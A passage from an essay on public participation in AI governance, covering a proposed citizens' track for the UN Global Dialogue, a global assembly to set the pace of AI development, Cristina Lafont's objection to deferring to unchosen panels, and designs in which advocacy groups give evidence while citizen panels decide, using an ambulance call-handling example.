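The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, civil society, academics and technical experts, according to the United Nations. That list doesn't include ordinary citizens. A campaign wants to add them through a "citizens' track" connecting citizens' assemblies around the world to the official talks. According to Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026), campaigners presented the idea in Geneva in April 2026. They drew on the first such track for climate policy, at the 2025 UN climate conference in Brazil. They launched the AI track on 7 July, during the Dialogue's first meeting, at a Geneva roundtable co-organized by Connected by Data (2026).

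In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks the organizers of AI summits and the Dialogue to create "docking points", where officials would hear and consider assemblies' conclusions. He also asks foundations to fund local assemblies and the work of connecting them to the talks. At the end of July the campaign was still recommending ways for the UN to support a citizens track, so the proposal had apparently not been adopted.

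In September 2026 the Citizens' Track on AI website listed 31 supporters, all of them organizations, university bodies or projects. So the demand to hear from unaffiliated citizens comes from advocates, some of whom, such as Missions Publiques, are paid to organize citizen participation. That is a reason to check the claims made for the idea, though not to reject it. Davies writes that participation builds "deep public legitimacy" and increases resistance to capture. The survey experiments don't support such a strong claim about legitimacy, and resistance to capture depends on who chooses the experts and who summarizes the results. If one organization condensed hundreds of local assemblies into a two-page statement for diplomats, it would have more influence than any of the assemblies.

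Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to help set the pace of AI development. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which the hunters can catch a stag only if they all help. Each hunter would rather share the stag, but will chase a hare if they think the others are about to leave. Companies and governments might likewise prefer to slow down together but keep racing because they don't trust each other. Landemore and Tang argue that these companies and governments need verification and a witness that everyone finds credible.

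A global assembly would be more credible than an evaluator hired by the companies. But if its 100 members were drawn in proportion to population, about four would come from the United States, and there would be roughly an even chance of having nobody from Kenya. The US and Chinese governments would both have to trust whoever ran the lottery and briefed the members.

### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that citizens have no good reason to defer to a panel they didn't choose. Goldberg summarizes the argument, which goes roughly like this:

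1. Panelists learn about an issue and often change their views.
2. Other citizens haven't been through this, so they can't know whether they would have changed their views in the same way.
3. They also didn't choose the panelists and can't hold them to account.
4. So letting the panel decide would require "blind deference", which is undemocratic.

The first two steps undermine the idea that panelists are "people like me", because a panel that resembles the public on the first day may no longer do so by the last. Lafont thinks this matters most on controversial issues, where many citizens will find that "the majority of the sample is not like them". In Ontario, for example, a citizens' assembly recommended a new voting system by a large majority, but only about 37% of voters supported it in a 2007 referendum.

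The third step applies to unelected advocates too. The panel is worse in one respect, because it usually disbands after the consultation, while people can still complain to a charity.

One reply is that everyone has to rely on other people's judgment. Some theorists argue that this shortcut is useful because most citizens don't have time to study every issue. This is true, but people normally have some evidence that the judgment they rely on is sound, such as a doctor's training or a union's record. Most people know little or nothing about citizens' panels, so they don't yet have much reason to trust one.

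A better reply is to let the public decide afterwards. Ireland held referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion after citizens' panels had considered them, and voters approved both changes. This meets the objection because nobody had to defer to the panel. But a chatbot company has users in most of the world and no electorate, so it can't easily do the same. The Polish city of Gdańsk instead implements recommendations that more than 80% of a panel supports, which protects the public from narrow panel votes but still gives it no say in the decision.

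Lafont accepts that panels can be useful if they only advise. They can tell the public what people might think with more information, or warn officials that they are ignoring public opinion. The political theorist Hubertus Buchstein worries that people will lose interest in taking part if nothing depends on what they say. This is a real drawback, though a company could reduce it by promising to answer every recommendation in writing.

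When an AI company doesn't convene a panel, its staff usually decide alone rather than holding a public vote, and the public didn't choose the staff either. Lafont's objection is therefore a weak reason to prefer the staff's decision to the panel's, but a strong reason not to announce that "the public has decided" because 100 people agreed on something. The objection applies even more strongly to a global assembly on the pace of AI, whose decision would affect billions of people who had never heard of the assembly.

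### Delegates give evidence, citizens decide

Organizers can combine the two methods. Kahane and colleagues describe several ways of doing this, each with its own weakness.

| Design | What the delegates do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | Give evidence and answer the panel's questions | The organizers choose the witnesses |
| Advisers | Check the briefing papers before the panel meets | The papers leave out whatever a powerful group dislikes |
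| Delegates first | Set the agenda and broad policy | The main choices are over before the citizens arrive |
| Separate forums | Discuss the subject at the same time as the citizens | Officials decide how to combine the results |
| Joint panel | Sit and deliberate with the citizens | The citizens defer to people who know more |

For most questions about what AI should do, the witness design seems best, because it draws on what delegates know without giving them votes on behalf of people who never authorized them. It also partly solves the problem that a panel may include no one from a small group. A charity can tell the panel about stuttering even if none of the 100 members stutters.

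In the ambulance service's case, the charity might ask for a wait of ten seconds instead of three, and the vendor might reply that this would slow down the queue. Suppose the service gets 5,000 calls a day and one in 20 includes a long silence. Seven more seconds on each of those 250 calls would add about 29 minutes a day across all lines. The residents don't need to represent anyone to see that this is a small delay to accept in order to avoid hanging up on people in the middle of a word. If the vendor's figures had shown that the change would delay hundreds of other patients, the residents would have had a harder choice, and they would have been better placed to make it than the charity or the vendor.

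The design works only if the choice of witnesses is fair. The service could let the charity and the vendor each name a witness, publish who pays each one, and let residents call others. Česnulaitytė reports that members of citizens' assemblies can commonly ask for more experts or stakeholders if they think something is missing. This helps only if they know enough to notice the gap, so it would be wise to first hold a short separate meeting with people who stutter and give their questions to the panel.

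Delegates can also make the panel's work harder. Kahane and colleagues warn that citizens may dismiss a good argument because they dislike the organization making it, and that hearing from a group doesn't stop it from lobbying against the result. The service can't prevent such lobbying and shouldn't try. The charity should be free to publish its disagreement, particularly if the panel chooses three seconds, because people who stutter didn't choose the panel but will still have to use the phone line.

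Some decisions also need a commitment that a panel can't give. If the agent will work only when paramedics check its notes after each call, the service has to negotiate those checks with their union, because only the union can agree to them on the paramedics' behalf. The panel can still judge whether callers deserve the checks.
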